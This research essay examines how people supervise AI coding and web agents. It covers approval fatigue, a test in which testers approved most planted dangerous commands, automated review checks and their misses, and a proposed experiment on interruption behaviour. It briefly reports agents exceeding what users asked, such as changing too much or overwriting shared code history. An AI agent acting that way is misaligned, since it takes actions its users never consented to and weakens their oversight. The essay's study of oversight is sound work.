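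Fewer interventions can also mean that the agent needs less help. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The intervention average covers sessions of every difficulty, so it doesn't show that people intervened less on the hardest tasks. But both changes fit the formula, in which a higher p makes interruptions less worthwhile.

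Some interruptions become unnecessary because the agent asks first. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than people interrupted it. A question from the agent should disrupt the work less than an interruption at an arbitrary moment, since no command is half finished when the agent asks. However, an agent that is wrongly confident it understands the task has no reason to ask.

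Independent research also finds that many developers still step in. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. About 69% of the respondents who answered questions on oversight said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, 57% of whom said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Both surveys rely on self-reports from volunteers, who may be unusually interested in agents.

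Most of these interventions concern the direction of the work. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, 54% because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% because it was changing more than they had asked. Fewer (34%) intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Claude Code users also interrupted most often to supply missing context or a correction.

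People interrupt web agents for similar reasons. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), participants stepped in when an agent ignored a price limit, got stuck in a loop or struggled with a page. Some also realised only while watching that they had left out a preference, such as the brand of toothpaste they wanted. Users can't include a preference in the original request if they only think of it later, so better instructions would not remove the need for interruptions.

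### Prompts that people stop reading

The clearest decline in supervision is in how people handle approval prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 97% of them. Most of the proposed actions may have been safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users also rejected 39% of the whole plans that the agent presented for approval. People evidently do read and refuse some requests, especially those about the agent's overall plan.

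To test whether people notice danger, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one approval prompt with the text of a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could run, whatever the tester answered. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the test was about approvals.

The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, a model that reviews actions in place of the user, blocked it in 937, or 89%. The check blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only six that the check had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of commands stopped by about half a percentage point over the check alone.

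The testers also got worse with repetition, an effect called **approval fatigue**. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue within a session explains only part of the problem, because even at the start they missed about five in six dangerous commands. Low stakes may explain some of the rest. The testers were not working on their own code, and someone whose company's database was at risk might have read more carefully.

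The prompts themselves are another likely cause. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the actions went through on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains, and even a careful reader couldn't tell from the prompt what that code would do.

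One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed said that permission prompts defeated the purpose of using an agent, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". In the survey, about a third of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and a fifth approved them by default. Time pressure also makes people less careful. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work said he wouldn't read anything and would test the result afterwards.

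Many Claude Code users have gone further and removed the permission prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told the harness not to ask again about shell commands.

Letting users write rules in advance may not solve the problem. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some decided whether to approve each action, some relied on an automated review, and some wrote rules about which consequences to allow. The rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. Participants had set most rules to "ask", which left the decision to a person when the action came up, and people approved most of the actions that went too far.

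### Trust and changed defaults

People also check less because they have come to trust the agent. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, about 32% of respondents said they paid less attention once an agent had performed reliably. This can be reasonable. If p rises from 0.8 to 0.95 in the earlier example, the gain from interrupting every run falls from 0.09 to about 0.02, which makes close supervision harder to justify.

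Justified trust and inattention are difficult to tell apart from behaviour alone. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents, including GitHub Copilot, Devin, Codex and Cursor, submitted to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on the code fell by 22% from the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last tenth.

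Yu and colleagues rule out some simple explanations, since the submissions didn't get smaller and approval of code written by people in the same projects fell over the period. They think habituation, in which people respond less to something they see repeatedly, fits the data better than trust alone, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code would produce the same pattern, since a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to comment on. All four agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality directly. A test with planted faults, like Anthropic's dangerous commands, would distinguish habituation from better code.

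Some evidence suggests that trust in agents isn't the only reason people supervise them less. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 73% of developers knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents, or of a worrying practice. Of these, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of developers who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. If developers skipped close review mainly because they thought agents were safe, those who knew of problems should have been more careful.

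Changes to the software can reduce how often people approve an agent's actions, even if nobody's attitude changes. Claude Code originally asked new users to approve each action unless they chose otherwise, so part of the rise in automatic approval was probably people changing a setting they disliked. In August 2026, automated review replaced those prompts by default, although users and administrators could choose another mode. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. Comparisons of approvals before and after these dates therefore reflect Anthropic's decision as well as users' habits.

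The automated check replaces some kinds of supervision better than others. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, someone who had written "clean up the PR" had not agreed to overwrite the history of the shared code. Anthropic concedes that for people who review every action carefully, the check is "arguably a regression".

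The automated check also can't replace most of the corrections people make. If a user meant version 3 of a file format and the agent is writing version 2, every action is safe, so the check won't block any of them and the user still has to notice the mistake and interrupt.

### Are people afraid of derailing the task?

There is some evidence that people supervise agents less because prompts are tiresome, because their trust grows, and because defaults change. There is much less evidence that they do so for fear of derailing the task. It comes mainly from *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025), a study that watched 31 people use an agent for the first time, either OpenAI's Operator or a general-purpose agent named Manus. Manus invites users to send messages while it works, but some participants hesitated because they wondered whether a new message would derail the agent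 or make it lose progress.

The participants were beginners in hour-long sessions, and those who hesitated may have done so more because the interface was unfamiliar than because they expected the agent to lose its progress. Shome and colleagues don't report how many hesitated or whether any agent actually lost progress. Other participants asked for more ways to interrupt, including a pause button for when the agent was "going off the rails".

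Experienced users do have reasons to worry. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 25% of developers often lost progress when an agent's context reset unexpectedly, and 37% often restarted sessions that had become too long or confused. The researchers compared such problems with developers' satisfaction with their work, but don't report comparing them with how often developers interrupt agents. An easy first step would be to check whether developers who lose progress more often also intervene less, although this couldn't show which causes which.

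Other observations suggest that people interrupt more when more is at stake. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), developers stopped the agent early in 39% of responses with more than three actions and in 9% of shorter ones. Several participants were uneasy about losing track of the changes. However, a longer response also gives people more time to stop it. Even four actions are few compared with a run of several hours, so the finding is weak evidence about whether someone would stop a run that long.

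Past losses can also make people quicker to stop an agent. Some participants in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* stopped the agent before it could make a mistake, particularly in tasks they had already repeated because of earlier errors. They feared what it would do if they let it continue. Fear of losing work can therefore make people interrupt more or less, depending on whether they think it is riskier to stop the agent or leave it alone.

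A brief search found no experiment that tests whether the cost of interrupting an agent makes people interrupt less. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) criticizes existing work on steering these agents more broadly, calling it "largely descriptive or peripheral".

### An experiment that would settle it

The experiment would have to vary how much work the agent loses when interrupted and keep everything else the same. Participants could supervise an agent on a series of 30-minute tasks, with the same model, the same display of its progress and no approval prompts. In a practice session, researchers would randomly assign half of them to a harness that resumes well after an interruption and the other half to one that loses some of the agent's work each time.

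In the main session, everyone would use the harness that resumes well. In half of the tasks, the agent would make a planned mistake, such as using the wrong version of a file format, and the researchers would record whether and when each person interrupted. They would also record interruptions in the tasks without a mistake, to see how often people disturb good runs. The researchers should pay participants according to how many tasks end correctly, so that lost work can lower their pay.

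If fear of derailing the task matters, people who lost work during practice should interrupt fewer of the bad runs, or interrupt them later. The difference should be larger when the mistake comes 25 minutes into the task than after five, because more work is at stake. Tiresome prompts and defaults couldn't explain this difference, since both groups would have the same ones. A harness that loses work could also make people trust the agent less, but lower trust should make them interrupt more, which would hide the effect of fear. Asking participants beforehand how likely they think the agent is to make a mistake, and how much work they expect a stop to destroy, would help separate the effects of trust and fear.

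If 50% of people in one group interrupt a bad run and 40% in the other do, the study would need about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference from a single run each. Several runs per person would reduce that number. A company with its own agent could run a simpler version on real users by showing half of them a message such as "Your progress is saved if you stop", provided the message was true. If the message alone made people stop more bad runs, some of them must have been letting bad runs continue because they thought stopping would lose progress.

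Another group should use the poor harness in both sessions, to show whether people hold back from interrupting by a sensible amount. When an interruption causes a loss of a third, leaving a doubtful run alone can be the right decision. Persuading people to interrupt more would then make the results worse, and the remedy would be to fix the harness.

### Has oversight shrunk or only changed?

Anthropic argues that experienced users who approve fewer actions still oversee the agent, but by watching it and stepping in when it matters instead of approving everything. The formula partly supports this argument, because selective interruptions can be worthwhile even when each one is very disruptive. The approvals users gave up also seem to have been a weak safeguard, judging by how few dangerous commands the testers caught.

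People also keep control over what the agent should do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using a model to classify the decisions in each. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Together with the 39% of plans that users reject, this suggests they concentrate on the choices they care about most.

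But the argument assumes that people who stop approving actions still watch the agent, and many don't. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, about 40% of respondents said they let agents run with little active monitoring. Wu and colleagues found no signs that developers who gave agents more freedom made up for it elsewhere. Those developers tended to look less closely at the approval requests they still received, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards, such as restricting the agent's access.

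Watching an agent is also hard. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), participants couldn't predict whether an agent would need five seconds or an hour. Some switched to other work and lost their focus, while others stayed and felt they were wasting their time. Most found the agent's activity log impossible to follow. A 45-minute run makes these problems worse.

The interruption rate doesn't show whether people step in at the right moments. Suppose one turn in five goes off course. If people interrupted 9% of turns, they would catch fewer than half of the bad ones, even if they never interrupted a good one. That might be fine for the typical turn, which lasts about 45 seconds, because the user can correct the agent when it finishes. When the agent runs for much longer, uncaught mistakes could waste most of an hour. Better measures of oversight would be the share of bad runs that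 people stop and how much the agent has done before they stop it.

Interruptions and approvals also protect against different things. An approval prompt appears before the action, while an interruption usually comes after the user has seen something go wrong. That is early enough if the agent misunderstood a file format, because it can convert the files again, but too late if it has emailed a customer. People who give up approvals therefore lose a chance to prevent irreversible actions, even if they used it badly, and watching the agent more closely can't replace it.

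For reversible work, Anthropic's argument is mostly convincing, at least for users who do watch the agent. For irreversible actions, people supervise less than they did, and the automated check now does much of that job. It does so better than the testers did, but it can be wrong about what a user has agreed to. A sensible compromise would keep human approval for the few actions that nobody can undo, with a prompt that explains what the action will change. People might read these prompts if they saw three a day instead of three hundred. Wu and colleagues suggest a similar compromise, and also propose testing whether such previews lead to better decisions or only to more confident ones.
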